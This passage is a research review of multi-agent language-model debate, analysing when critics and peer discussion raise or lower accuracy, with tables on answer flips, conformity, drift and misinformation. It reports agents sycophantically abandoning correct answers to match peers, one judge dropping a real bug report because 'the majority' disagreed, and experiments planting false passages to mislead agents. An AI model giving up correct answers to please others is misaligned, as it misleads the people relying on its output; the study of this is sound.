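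| Generator's accuracy | f = 1 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% | 95% |
| 95% | 95% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| 98% | 98% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

When the generator is right 98 per cent of the time, the critic has to be right more than 98 per cent of the time for another round to help, even if every repair succeeds. A critic that approved everything would already be right 98 per cent of the time, so this requirement is less extreme than it sounds. To exceed 98 per cent, the critic has to find some of the few errors while making almost no false objections.

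### Weaknesses of the condition

The condition uses one number, c, for both how well the critic notices errors and how well it leaves right answers alone. One number is enough if every repair succeeds, because the net gain is then c − g however the critic's mistakes are split between missing errors and changing right answers. If some repairs fail, the net gain also depends on that split.

Two critics that each judge 90 per cent of outputs correctly can have opposite effects on accuracy. Suppose the generator is right 80 per cent of the time and can repair a fifth of the errors a critic finds. A cautious critic that finds half the errors and never objects to a right answer raises accuracy by 2 points. A strict critic that finds every error but also objects to one right answer in eight lowers accuracy by 6 points. The condition gives a loss of 4.4 points for both because it uses only their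 overall accuracy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula for verifiers avoids this problem by using a separate rate for each kind of mistake.

The condition also assumes that a right answer is lost whenever the generator accepts a false objection, although the generator might recheck its work and arrive at the same answer. It also assumes that the generator accepts good and bad objections equally often. But when Parmar and colleagues told the generator to act only on objections that cited specific evidence, it mainly rejected the unfounded ones, which can make a harmful critic helpful. They interpret this as an increase in the critic's effective accuracy, but c then depends partly on the generator.

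An extension to tasks with several connected steps has a more basic fault. One bad objection can spoil later steps too, and Parmar and colleagues give this as a reason critics do so much harm in such tasks. But their formula multiplies the expected change by 1 − ρβ, where ρ is the dependence between steps, from 0 to 1, and β is the number of later steps that a bad objection spoils. This factor makes an expected loss smaller when it should make it larger. With full dependence (ρ = 1) and their own estimate of 1.3 for β, the factor is −0.3, which turns an expected loss into a gain.

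### What the correct predictions show

Parmar and colleagues report that the condition correctly predicted the direction of debate's effect on all nine of their task types. For these predictions, they entered the critic's accuracy as "high" where the critic could look up the evidence and "low" where the task called for judgement, instead of measuring it. They also assigned the repair probabilities by task type. The condition is very hard to contradict when its main variable has no numerical value.

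Two of the tasks show how much the label "high" leaves open about a critic's accuracy. In one, the model decided whether two records described the same thing. The generator was right 98 per cent of the time, so debate would be predicted to help only if "high" meant more than 98 per cent. Debate raised the score to 100 per cent, but on 50 questions that is a difference of one answer. In the other task, the model located a single error in a table. The baseline was 67 per cent, and the critic's accuracy was again labelled "high". A critic that was right 98 per cent of the time would have added about 31 points if the generator had complied and every repair had succeeded, but the observed gain was 0.2 points. "High" may have meant something much lower for this task, but then the label alone can't establish that the critic was more than 98 per cent accurate on the first.

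At least one of the successes was an explanation of a result already observed, rather than a prediction. The team first divided the tasks into detection, which debate improved, and generation, which debate made worse. Debate then improved a repair task, which didn't fit this pattern, and the team presents the condition as the explanation.

They also ran two numerical tests using the simpler rule that debate helps when c is greater than g, which is equivalent to the full condition only when every repair succeeds. For error detection, they used the precision of the debate's final output, 0.685, as a stand-in for the critic's accuracy and compared it with the single agent's precision of 0.279. Since the stand-in is itself a result of the debate, the comparison shows only that debate raised precision. For writing data-cleaning steps, they compared a single-agent score of 0.814 with a critic accuracy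 of 0.481, which is the share of steps added during debate that addressed real problems in the data. That share doesn't measure how often the critic objected to steps that were already right.

The claim of no false positives across 19 published comparisons has similar limits. The paper's main table lists ten of them with a "high" or "low" rating for the critic and an approximate repair probability, but without the baseline accuracy needed to evaluate the inequality. Parmar and colleagues also allow for cases where the condition looked favourable but debate had no effect, on the grounds that the baseline was already high. But the baseline is one of the condition's three terms, so a prediction that included it would have covered those cases.

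The predictions support a rule of thumb that critics tend to help when they can check each output against a source and hurt otherwise. They don't establish the numerical condition or the accuracy at which a critic begins to do harm.

A direct test would give the critic outputs already known to be right or wrong, and measure separately the share of errors it finds and the share of right outputs it challenges. Those rates, with a measured repair rate, would then predict the result of a debate on new tasks. At a baseline of 98 per cent, 1,000 outputs include 20 errors. If the critic found half of them and every repair succeeded, the debate would gain 10 right answers. Accepted objections to 11 of the 980 right outputs would turn that gain into a net loss.

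## Experiments that count correct answers lost and gained

Several teams have recorded agents' answers before and after discussion and counted how many changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. In some experiments, agents lost more right answers than they gained, while in others, groups corrected three wrong answers for every right one they lost. The results differ partly because the teams used different models, counted different things and made different comparisons.

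### Strong and weak models in one group

Wynn and colleagues formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Some groups had three copies of one model, and others mixed two or all three models. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (school and professional subjects) and GSM8K (grade-school math word problems). The agents twice read one another's answers and revised their own, and the team repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The team compared each group's final vote with a vote over its first answers, so any difference came from the revisions.

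All ten groups became less accurate on CommonsenseQA, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. Seven became less accurate on MMLU, and four did on GSM8K. The table gives the vote before and after discussion for six of the groups.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
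| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

These scores have standard errors of roughly one to four points, so a drop of a point or two could be chance. The losses of seven or eight points when one Mistral agent joined two Llama agents are less likely to be chance, because they appear on all three benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, the scores of all ten groups fell, which also suggests a real effect, although the groups share models and so are not ten independent tests.

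The losses are smallest where the group started out most accurate. Three copies of GPT-4o-mini scored 94.0 per cent on GSM8K before discussion and 94.4 per cent after it. Replacing one of them with Mistral, which solved only a third of these problems on its own, made little difference.

Wynn and colleagues also classified each agent's changes of answer. Changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right, and still did in the second round. The results appear in charts without numbers, so readers can't calculate a harmful flip rate or a recovery rate. Raw counts also tend to show more harmful flips when most answers start out right, because there are more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

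Promising agents a reward for right answers did not make changes from right to wrong significantly rarer, and in many cases they became more common. The prompt told each agent that it would receive a payoff of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximise the total. The idea came from surveys in which paying people for right answers reduced partisan bias. The agents received nothing, so the experiment tested a change of wording rather than a real incentive.

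### Ten copies of one model, with two controls

Wynn and colleagues did not test agents that revised their answers without seeing those of peers, so their counts include any changes that a second attempt alone would have caused. Bertalanič and Fortuna added that control. They ran ten copies each of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B for three rounds. Agents answered independently in the first round. In each of the next two, every agent saw its nine peers' answers, their stated confidence and up to 140 tokens of reasoning from each. The researchers warned agents in the prompt that their peers might be wrong.

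The controls kept the ten agents and the final vote, but each agent revised its answer either alone or after reading reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard questions, and every other combination of model and benchmark used 100.

| Model and benchmark | One agent, one attempt | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone | Tokens per question, debate / alone | Debate against the better control |
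|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 / 5,396 | p < 0.001 |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 / 10,707 | p < 0.001 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 / 5,335 | p = 0.155 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 / 6,170 | p < 0.001 |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 / 12,831 | p = 0.002 |
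| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 / 7,009 | p = 0.131 |

In the first row, debate more than doubled Qwen's accuracy, but the control agents, which never saw a peer's answer, did slightly better using less than a third of the tokens. The single attempt was also a weak baseline, because the agent was asked for no more than four lines of working. A single Qwen agent given more room and told to check its work reached 43.5 per cent.

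Debate scored below the better control in all six cases, but neither Llama difference was statistically significant. The most reliable result is for Qwen on GSM-Hard, where debate scored between 58.2 and 59.4 per cent in its three runs and no run of either control scored below 60.4.

Qwen's result on MMLU-Hard is much less stable. Debate scored 63, 65 and 54 per cent, so the average depends heavily on one bad run. When the team raised the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, debate scored 61.7 per cent and revising alone scored 60.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.597).

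The significance tests need some caution. The test at the higher temperature treats 100 questions answered three times each as 300 separate items, which overstates the evidence. At least one published p-value also disagrees with the paper's own counts. For Llama on GSM-Hard, revising alone succeeded in about 20 cases where debate failed, and debate succeeded in about 15 where revising alone failed. Those counts give a p-value near 0.5 rather than the published 0.155, though neither is significant.

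### Better agents, worse votes

In three of the six cases, agents were right more often on average after debate than after revising alone, but the group's vote was right less often.

| Model and benchmark | Average agent, debate | Average agent, alone | Vote, debate | Vote, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 56.1% | 54.0% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 36.9% | 32.2% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
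| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 43.8% | 42.4% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

For Qwen on GSM-Hard, the vote was 7.0 points more accurate than the average agent when agents revised alone, but only 2.7 points more accurate after debate. On average, 83.5 per cent of the agents in a debate ended up giving the group's most common answer, compared with 73.0 per cent of those revising alone. Debate made individual answers slightly more accurate, but it also made the agents' errors more alike, which lowered the vote's accuracy by more than the individual gains raised it.

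This also means that harmful flips can't explain the whole deficit. In debates on GSM-Hard, Qwen's harmful flip rate was 6.9 per cent, close to the control rates of 6.2 per cent for agents revising alone and 7.1 per cent for agents reading unrelated reasoning. The agents would probably have lost most of these right answers even without peers.

On GSM-Hard, by contrast, Ministral scored less than half as much with debate as it did by revising alone. A similar earlier result on MMLU-Hard was partly a formatting problem. With a limit of 350 tokens per response, 82.2 per cent of Ministral's responses in the last round of debate hit the limit before giving an answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens shrank the gap between debate and revising alone from 26.3 points to 3.3. The GSM-Hard runs kept the 350-token limit. Almost all answers there were readable, so missing answers don't explain the drop,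 but the limit may still have cut some reasoning short.

Mixing models did not reliably help. In preliminary tests, Bertalanič and Fortuna formed groups from five copies of one model and five of another. In three of four comparisons, the mixed debate scored 12 to 25 points below a debate among copies of the better model. In the fourth, Llama and Ministral together scored 62.0 per cent on GSM-Hard, compared with 39.3 and 20.7 per cent when each debated only copies of itself. The same mixed group scored 12 points lower when its agents revised alone, so the exchange itself may have helped.

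### Debates that end without a majority

Discussion can also break up an agreement without producing a new one. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) gave medical questions to three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B and let them revise their answers once after reading one another's responses. On 500 licensing-exam questions from the MedQA benchmark, the share without a majority answer rose from 0.4 to 15.2 per cent. On 499 questions from MedThink-Bench, which offers more answer options, it rose from 5.6 to 14.2 per cent. With Llama 3.3 70B, only 2 per cent of 100 MedThink-Bench questions lacked a majority after the exchange.

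Debate hardly changed accuracy. The Qwen group scored 84.2 per cent on MedQA after debate, compared with 83.8 per cent for three agents that voted without any exchange, and both scored 41.5 per cent on MedThink-Bench. The MedQA score after debate is surprising because it means 421 right answers, when only 424 questions still had a majority. Either almost all of those majorities were right, or some questions without a majority were marked right. Either way, the 15.2 per cent of questions left without a majority is not a count of right answers lost.

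The format of the responses may also have contributed. After debate, some agents gave an answer with no reasoning that the software could extract. Wang and Yang also tested a format in which every step had to contain a claim and a named medical fact supporting it, and every agent had to say whether it agreed with its peers' claims. With this format, only 0.4 per cent of questions on each benchmark lacked a majority after debate. Accuracy on both benchmarks was 2.4 points below that of the independent vote, a difference that was not significant.

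### More rounds on easy and hard problems

If revision disturbs answers that are already right, extra rounds should do more harm on easy problems. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the number of rounds with two of Google's Gemini models in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*. More rounds raised accuracy on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, and lowered it on the easier GSM8K. They suggest that redundant messages on easy problems lead agents to consider unlikely special cases. They show the trend only as curves, and because there are only 60 AIME problems, a single answer changes that score by 1.7 points.

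On each problem, they compared one agent with a debate among three agents over two rounds. Their item counts support the claim about AIME better than the claim about GSM8K.

| Benchmark | Comparisons | Only the single agent right | Only the debate right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, six models | 3,000 | 84 | 87 |
| AIME, seven models | 420 | 1 | 25 |

On GSM8K, the easier benchmark, the wins and losses are about equal, as expected from two equally good systems. A debate of this length therefore shows no overall harm there. The advantage on AIME is too lopsided to be chance, but the discussion may not have caused it, because the debate had three agents and a vote while the single agent had one attempt.

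### Majorities lost and majorities corrected

Counts of individual agents' flips can exaggerate the damage to a group. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, count changes in the group's majority answer instead. A *collapse* is a change from a right majority to a wrong one, and a *correction* is the reverse. In one example, three copies of the model GLM-4.6 debated 200 questions, starting with 152 right majorities and 48 wrong ones. Six of the right majorities collapsed and five of the wrong ones were corrected. Accuracy fell only from 76.0 to 75.5 per cent, although 11 majority answers had changed between right and wrong.

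Most of their data come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Three copies of a model answered each question and then revised three times. The 6,525 debates among models that the team ran itself produced 251 collapses and 804 corrections, so discussion raised accuracy by 8.5 points over a vote on the first answers.

That gain includes cases in which the group had no majority at first and then found the right answer, which is useful but different from overturning a wrong consensus. When all three agents gave different answers, the scoring counted the alphabetically first one as the majority. In a subset of the data, about one in ten majorities came from such a tie.

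The number of revisions is a poor guide to the number of losses. In these debates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, about 0.7 on Li and colleagues' measure, but Claude lost 2.2 per cent of its correct majorities and Llama lost 8.5 per cent. The Qwen models lost between 5 and 48 per cent.

Before any debate, Li and colleagues also measured separately how often agents lost and gained right answers when challenged. They asked agents each question again with one of eight objections, which varied in the strength of the argument (four levels) and in whether two other agents were said to agree. The *adversarial channel* is the chance that an agent with a right answer abandons it, and the *corrective channel* is the chance that an agent with a wrong answer reaches the right one. Model families with a higher sum of the two channels also lost more right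 majorities in debate (a rank correlation of 0.89 over seven families). But a family's initial accuracy predicted those losses almost as well, so the sum may mostly reflect how weak the models are.

### Peers compared with a private second attempt

In a follow-up, Li and colleagues started each debate and its control from the same saved first answers. Agents in the control revised privately, seeing only their own previous response. The researchers also now treated ties as undecided. In 12 multiple-choice settings, debate was 1.4 to 4.8 points more accurate than private revision when ties counted as wrong. When a tie instead earned the average score of a random choice among the tied answers, debate ranged from 1.6 points more accurate to 0.4 points less accurate.

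Bertalanič and Fortuna found instead that agents did better alone. Ties probably explain part of the difference between the two experiments. When three agents give three different answers, none has a majority, and reading one another's work helps the agents settle on one. Ten agents seldom tie, so they gain less from converging and lose more when their errors stop being independent. The experiments also used different models, questions and prompts, so team size may not be the only reason.

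The follow-up included models that write out long reasoning before answering. The table shows some results on MMLU-Pro and on the hardest problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. R1-Distill is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, and gpt-oss-20b is an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Model and task | Right majorities lost | Wrong majorities corrected | Accuracy before → after |
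|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, MMLU-Pro | 87 of 472 (18.4%) | 42 of 344 (12.2%) | 47.2% → 47.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort, MMLU-Pro | 43 of 1,384 (3.1%) | 78 of 488 (16.0%) | 69.2% → 73.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort, MMLU-Pro | 33 of 1,491 (2.2%) | 49 of 402 (12.2%) | 74.6% → 77.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Pro | 9 of 754 (1.2%) | 7 of 212 (3.3%) | 75.4% → 76.3% |
| R1-Distill, MATH | 72 of 1,037 (6.9%) | 22 of 80 (27.5%) | 78.3% → 81.4% |
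| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 6 of 1,256 (0.5%) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 94.9% → 95.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH | 8 of 1,260 (0.6%) | 6 of 42 (14.3%) | 95.2% → 95.6% |

R1-Distill's result on MATH shows how much ties can matter. Its accuracy rose by three points even though it lost 50 more right majorities than it gained by correcting wrong ones. It began with 207 undecided questions, at least 91 of which ended with a right majority.

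Of these cases, the two Qwen models on MATH had the least room to improve through discussion, since about 95 per cent of their first votes were right. Even so, their accuracy rose slightly, partly because they settled some undecided questions correctly. They lost roughly one right majority in 200.

### Why agreement protects a right answer

A debate appears less likely to lose a right answer when more agents share it. Wynn and colleagues found that an agent abandoned a right answer most often when no peers agreed with it, and less often as more did. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in nine runs of 200 questions. When a right majority that a debate lost was compared with one that a debate kept, the lost one had more initial disagreement about 88 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. This figure is approximate because few right majorities were lost, at most seven for any model.

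Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, studied this pressure with logic puzzles in which agents work out whether each character always tells the truth, always lies or may do either. The agents discuss one character at a time and can revise their view after each discussion. Wu and colleagues found that pressure from the majority suppressed independent correction. This is bad when a lone agent has the right answer, but the same pressure should help a correct majority withstand a mistaken objection, and on easy items the majority usually starts out correct.

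Their final scores call for some caution because some of a team's right answers may have come from a model outside it. If the agents reached no majority on a character, GPT-5, a separate and stronger model, could decide. The usual team consisted of smaller models, including GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Qian tested newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6 and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. Groups of two or three discussed 50 questions about political and social issues, under instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Under friendly instructions, 71 to 96 per cent of replies reported strong agreement, compared with 10 to 19 per cent under hostile ones. But a model's final choice of position matched its first in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of comparisons.

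These questions had no right answers, so the result shows that the models' choices were stable, but not that discussion preserved correct answers. A model might also admit an arithmetic mistake more readily than it would change a political opinion. On easy items, stability above 90 per cent would not be enough to prevent a net loss of correct answers. If 99 per cent of answers were right at the start and 3.4 per cent of those became wrong, discussion would lose more correct answers than it could gain by correcting every wrong one.

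### How far the counts apply to consistently solved items

None of these experiments ran a single agent many times to find the items it solves consistently and then tested discussion on those items with fresh runs.

Wynn and colleagues report accuracy averaged over whole benchmarks, as do Wang and Yang. Gao and colleagues compare an easy benchmark with a hard one, but even the easy one, GSM8K, contains problems that a given model solves only some of the time. Bertalanič and Fortuna report flip rates for answers that were initially right, but these rates combine answers the model reliably gets right with those it got right by luck.

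Li and colleagues come closest by counting losses only where the majority was right at the start, but this filter is still loose. If three agents each have only a 0.6 chance of solving an item, most of them will be right in 65 per cent of runs, so many of the losses may come from items that a single agent often gets wrong. Since losses were concentrated where agents disagreed at the start, the rate on consistently solved items is probably lower than the rates in the table.

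Bertalanič and Fortuna's design could provide a more direct answer. Debate and private revision both begin with ten independent answers to each question. If a researcher grouped the questions by how many of the ten were right, luck in the first answers would affect both conditions equally. The difference between the two conditions on questions with ten right answers would then be a fair estimate of what the peers added or removed, although agents may still sometimes get some of those questions wrong.

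### From small models to current ones

The largest losses occur in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the losses are smaller in stronger models. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-32B, Bertalanič and Fortuna found no change from right to wrong in the last exchange of a debate. Debate still scored lower on GSM-Hard than revising alone, at 58.6 per cent compared with 63.0. The agents had already agreed almost completely, and no group changed its answer in that exchange, so the debate had also stopped correcting mistakes.

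With Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, changes from right to wrong made up less than 1 per cent of answers in every exchange. Debate raised the vote's accuracy on MMLU-Hard from 86 to 90 per cent and lowered it on GSM-Hard from 73 to 72 per cent. Each test had 100 questions, so the vote gained about four correct answers on MMLU-Hard and lost about one on GSM-Hard.

The results for gpt-oss-20b suggest that better reasoning reduces both the losses and the gains from discussion. Raising reasoning effort from low to medium cut the share of right majorities lost from 3.1 to 2.2 per cent, but it also cut the improvement in accuracy from discussion from 4.1 to 2.4 points.

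Ministral's harmful flip rate of 70 per cent is therefore a poor guide to current models. The tendency of copies to converge may apply better to them, since it was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model than in the smaller model in the same family.

The newer commercial models in these counts are mostly small or inexpensive. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash each had one collapse in 200 debates, which is compatible with a true rate above 2 per cent. That rate is too uncertain to tell whether discussion helps or harms a model that already gets 98 or 99 per cent of its answers right.

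## Why agents give up correct answers

A count of lost answers doesn't show why the agents changed them. An agent that abandons a right answer after reading its peers' messages might have changed it on a second attempt anyway. It might also have followed the majority, accepted a false statement in one of those messages, or lost track of the question in a long exchange. Researchers separate these causes by removing parts of the discussion and checking which answers still change.

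### Being asked again

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures *re-answering*, the changes a model makes merely because it gets the same question again. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions, and the researchers kept 1,040 on which the copies disagreed, giving 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. Each agent then revised its first answer under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

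The team counted a change as re-answering if it happened when the agent was alone. They called it *strict conformity* if the agent kept its answer when alone but adopted a peer's after seeing the peers' answers. In the remaining cases below, the agent adopted a peer's answer only after also reading the peers' reasoning.

| What the agent needed to see before it changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Total |
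|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (re-answering) | 452 (23.5%) | 727 (37.8%) | 744 (38.7%) | 1,923 |
| Peers' answers (strict conformity) | 295 (30.7%) | 349 (36.4%) | 316 (32.9%) | 960 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 166 (34.1%) | 146 (30.0%) | 175 (35.9%) | 487 |

Re-answering accounts for 452 of these 913 lost answers, or nearly half. The agents lost 24 per cent of their 1,918 initial right answers with no peers involved.

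That share is high partly because the team kept only questions on which the copies disagreed. On all 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, GPT-4o changed 8.8 per cent of its answers, right or wrong, when told to answer again, and 16.7 per cent when told to reconsider. A control without peers therefore needs the same wording as the debate. The rate also varies greatly between models. On the MMLU-Pro questions on which their own copies disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 per cent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 per cent when each worked alone.

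The table probably overstates conformity, because each agent had only one attempt per condition. In 1,094 of the 5,200 pairs, the agent changed its answer after seeing peers' answers but not when alone, and in 581 the reverse happened. If peers had no effect, these two numbers would be about equal. They differ by 513, about a tenth of all pairs, so some of the 960 cases of strict conformity may be ordinary variation between attempts. However, peers who agreed with an agent may have stopped it from changing its answer in some of the 581 pairs.

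Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, made a similar comparison with seven different models that judged whether computer programs were correct. On 280 programs, one round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 43 to 94 per cent. When the models took a second look alone, the share rose to 84 per cent, four fifths of the increase from debate. Showing the models their peers' verdicts without the reasoning produced 92 per cent of that increase.

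The judges changed between 10 and 12 per cent of their verdicts in every condition, so peers seem to have affected which way the judges changed more than how often. When Shu replaced the peers' verdicts with random ones, 89.5 per cent of changes went towards the majority of the random verdicts. This somewhat overstates the peers' influence, because the random verdicts were usually "correct" and most of the programs were in fact correct. The 280 programs were also easier than average, since the analysis excluded any program for which a judge's response was unreadable.

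### Agreement without a reason

*Conformity* means adopting an answer because others give it. *Sycophancy* means agreeing for the sake of harmony, at the expense of the task. Following a majority can be reasonable, because agreement among several peers is some evidence that their answer is right. After adjusting for how many peers shared an agent's first answer, Hao and colleagues found that agents gave up 24 per cent of right answers for a peer's wrong one. The agents gave up 33 per cent of wrong answers for a right one when at least one peer had it.

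Support from peers made a large difference. These are the shares of right answers that agents abandoned for a peer's wrong answer, among agents that had kept the right answer when asked again alone:

| Peers who shared the right answer | After seeing peers' answers | After also reading their reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None of 4 | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| 1 of 4 | 41.6% | 61.3% |
| 2 of 4 | 22.4% | 24.9% |
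| 3 of 4 | 6.3% | 6.5% |

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) proposed three measures of sycophancy in debates in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. The *disagreement collapse rate* is the share of questions that don't end with every agent right, among those on which agents initially disagree and at least one is right. The *negative agreement rate* is meant to capture how often an agent abandons a right answer during a disagreement, but the published formula counts groups in which nobody is right in the next round. The *sycophancy score* is GPT-5-mini's rating, from 0 to 100, of how far an agent in the exchange echoes others without reasoning independently.

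Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B scored 83.7 per cent on CommonsenseQA after debate, compared with 85.0 per cent for a single agent. Their collapse rate was 86 per cent, but that is not the share of right answers they lost, because the rate also counts debates in which both agents kept their original answers. In a group of three, it also counts cases where two agents are right and would win a vote.

Across the CommonsenseQA debates, the negative agreement rate and the sycophancy score correlated at 0.90. Yao and colleagues conclude that agents abandon right answers mainly through superficial agreement. But GPT-5-mini, which rated sycophancy, was instructed to look for agents that changed their answers to match others, so the two measures overlap. The study also has no control in which agents answer again without discussion.

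Changing the agents' instructions is a more direct test. The team wrote eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" prompt that puts accuracy first to a "peacemaker" prompt that tells an agent to please the others even if accuracy suffers. Two Qwen3-32B agents scored 82.0 per cent on CommonsenseQA when both were peacemakers and 83.6 per cent with no such prompt. The best of the 45 combinations scored 83.9 per cent. The peacemaker prompts lowered accuracy by less than two points, and prompts that discouraged pleasing others barely raised it, perhaps because they did not remove the models' underlying tendency to agree.

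In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested when an agent settles on its new answer. They made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. When an agent in a debate eventually changed its answer, this forced answer already matched the new one in 65 per cent of cases for Qwen3.5-9B, 52 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 per cent for Gemma 4 E4B. When agents revised alone, the figures were 22, 35 and 13 per cent. Much of the reasoning in a debate transcript may therefore justify a choice the model had already made.

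An agent's early choice may still be reasoned, because the agent has just read its peers' arguments. When Batra and colleagues showed Qwen its peers' reasoning and stated answers separately, the reasoning shifted its preference more than twice as much as the answers did. A peer's stated record of accuracy also influenced all three models more than a description of the peer as a professor. Both results suggest that agents respond to more than the number of peers who disagree.

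Some agents say they gave up a correct answer because the majority disagreed. In one of Shu's debates, a judge that had found a real bug dropped its objection on the grounds that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

### False information from a well-meaning peer

An agent can also mislead its peers because it has read something false. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one, two or all three agents in a group a short false passage that supported a wrong answer. No agent had instructions to deceive. The questions covered facts, everyday reasoning and moral judgement, and each group consisted of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B.

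A false passage lowers accuracy even when agents never communicate. To separate this effect from the spread of false information through discussion, the team compared each debate with a majority vote among three independent answers, with the same number of misinformed agents in both.

With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded peers who would have outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was usually better, by as much as 24 points when the agents voted at the end, because discussion gives members of a misinformed majority a chance to reconsider. The comparison is imperfect because debaters and independent agents had different system prompts. On the factual questions, the debate prompt alone lowered Llama's accuracy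 from 64 to 53 per cent.

When an uninformed agent disagreed with the misinformed agent, it was no more likely to adopt that agent's answer than when it disagreed with any other peer. The false answer spread because the misinformed agent disagreed with 50 to 93 per cent of its peers in the first turn, while an uninformed agent disagreed with 7 to 39 per cent. Agents also adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last (24 to 62 per cent of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17 per cent).

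For these debates, the team kept only passages that GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, two of the three models tested, both judged to support the intended wrong answer. On the moral questions, these passages lowered a single agent's accuracy by 57 to 81 points, while the full set of false passages lowered it by 27 to 43, so an average false passage would probably lower accuracy less in a debate too. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when all three agents were misinformed, and it did not measurably lower accuracy when the information was true.

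The argument that comes with a wrong answer also affects whether agents adopt it. Hao and colleagues presented agents with a right answer as their own previous answer, then showed them one peer's wrong answer, presented in four ways. The table gives the share of agents that adopted the wrong answer.

| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
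| A claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that solved nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

A plausible argument was the most effective way to get all three models to give up correct answers, while empty text made DeepSeek less likely to change its answer. Length may explain part of the longer messages' effect. The percentages don't apply to ordinary debates, because the team chose questions on which GPT-4o had already shown signs of giving up right answers. In about half the cases, the agent also hadn't given the answer presented as its "previous" one.

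### Drift in long discussions

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, use *problem drift* for a decline in the quality of a group's answer as the discussion moves away from the original task. They score the group's answer after each turn, from 0 to 1, and define the change as

FOCUSₜ = score after turn t − score after turn t − 1

A discussion has drifted if these changes sum to less than zero, and it has recovered if the sum later returns to zero or above.

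Three copies of Llama 3.1 70B, each with a different expert persona, discussed every question for seven turns. On knowledge and reasoning questions, 411 of 5,486 discussions got worse and 286 improved. Depending on the benchmark, 7 to 16 per cent of these discussions drifted at some point, and 19 to 45 per cent of those recovered. Drift was much more common in summarising, paraphrasing and translation (75 to 89 per cent), where the agents kept making small wording changes that could slightly lower the score.

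Eight human experts examined excerpts from 170 drifting discussions and could assign several labels to each. They found a lack of progress in 60, poor feedback in 45 and a lack of clarity, such as overanalysis, in 43. Only 35 involved an agent going off topic or failing to follow the task instructions.

On a multiple-choice question, this measure counts any change in the group's answer from right to wrong as drift, even if every agent stayed on topic. Some of the 411 losses could therefore come from re-answering, conformity or a false argument. To isolate drift, an experimenter would need to compare the debate with agents that revise alone for seven turns, and perhaps with a second debate that repeats the question and task at every turn.

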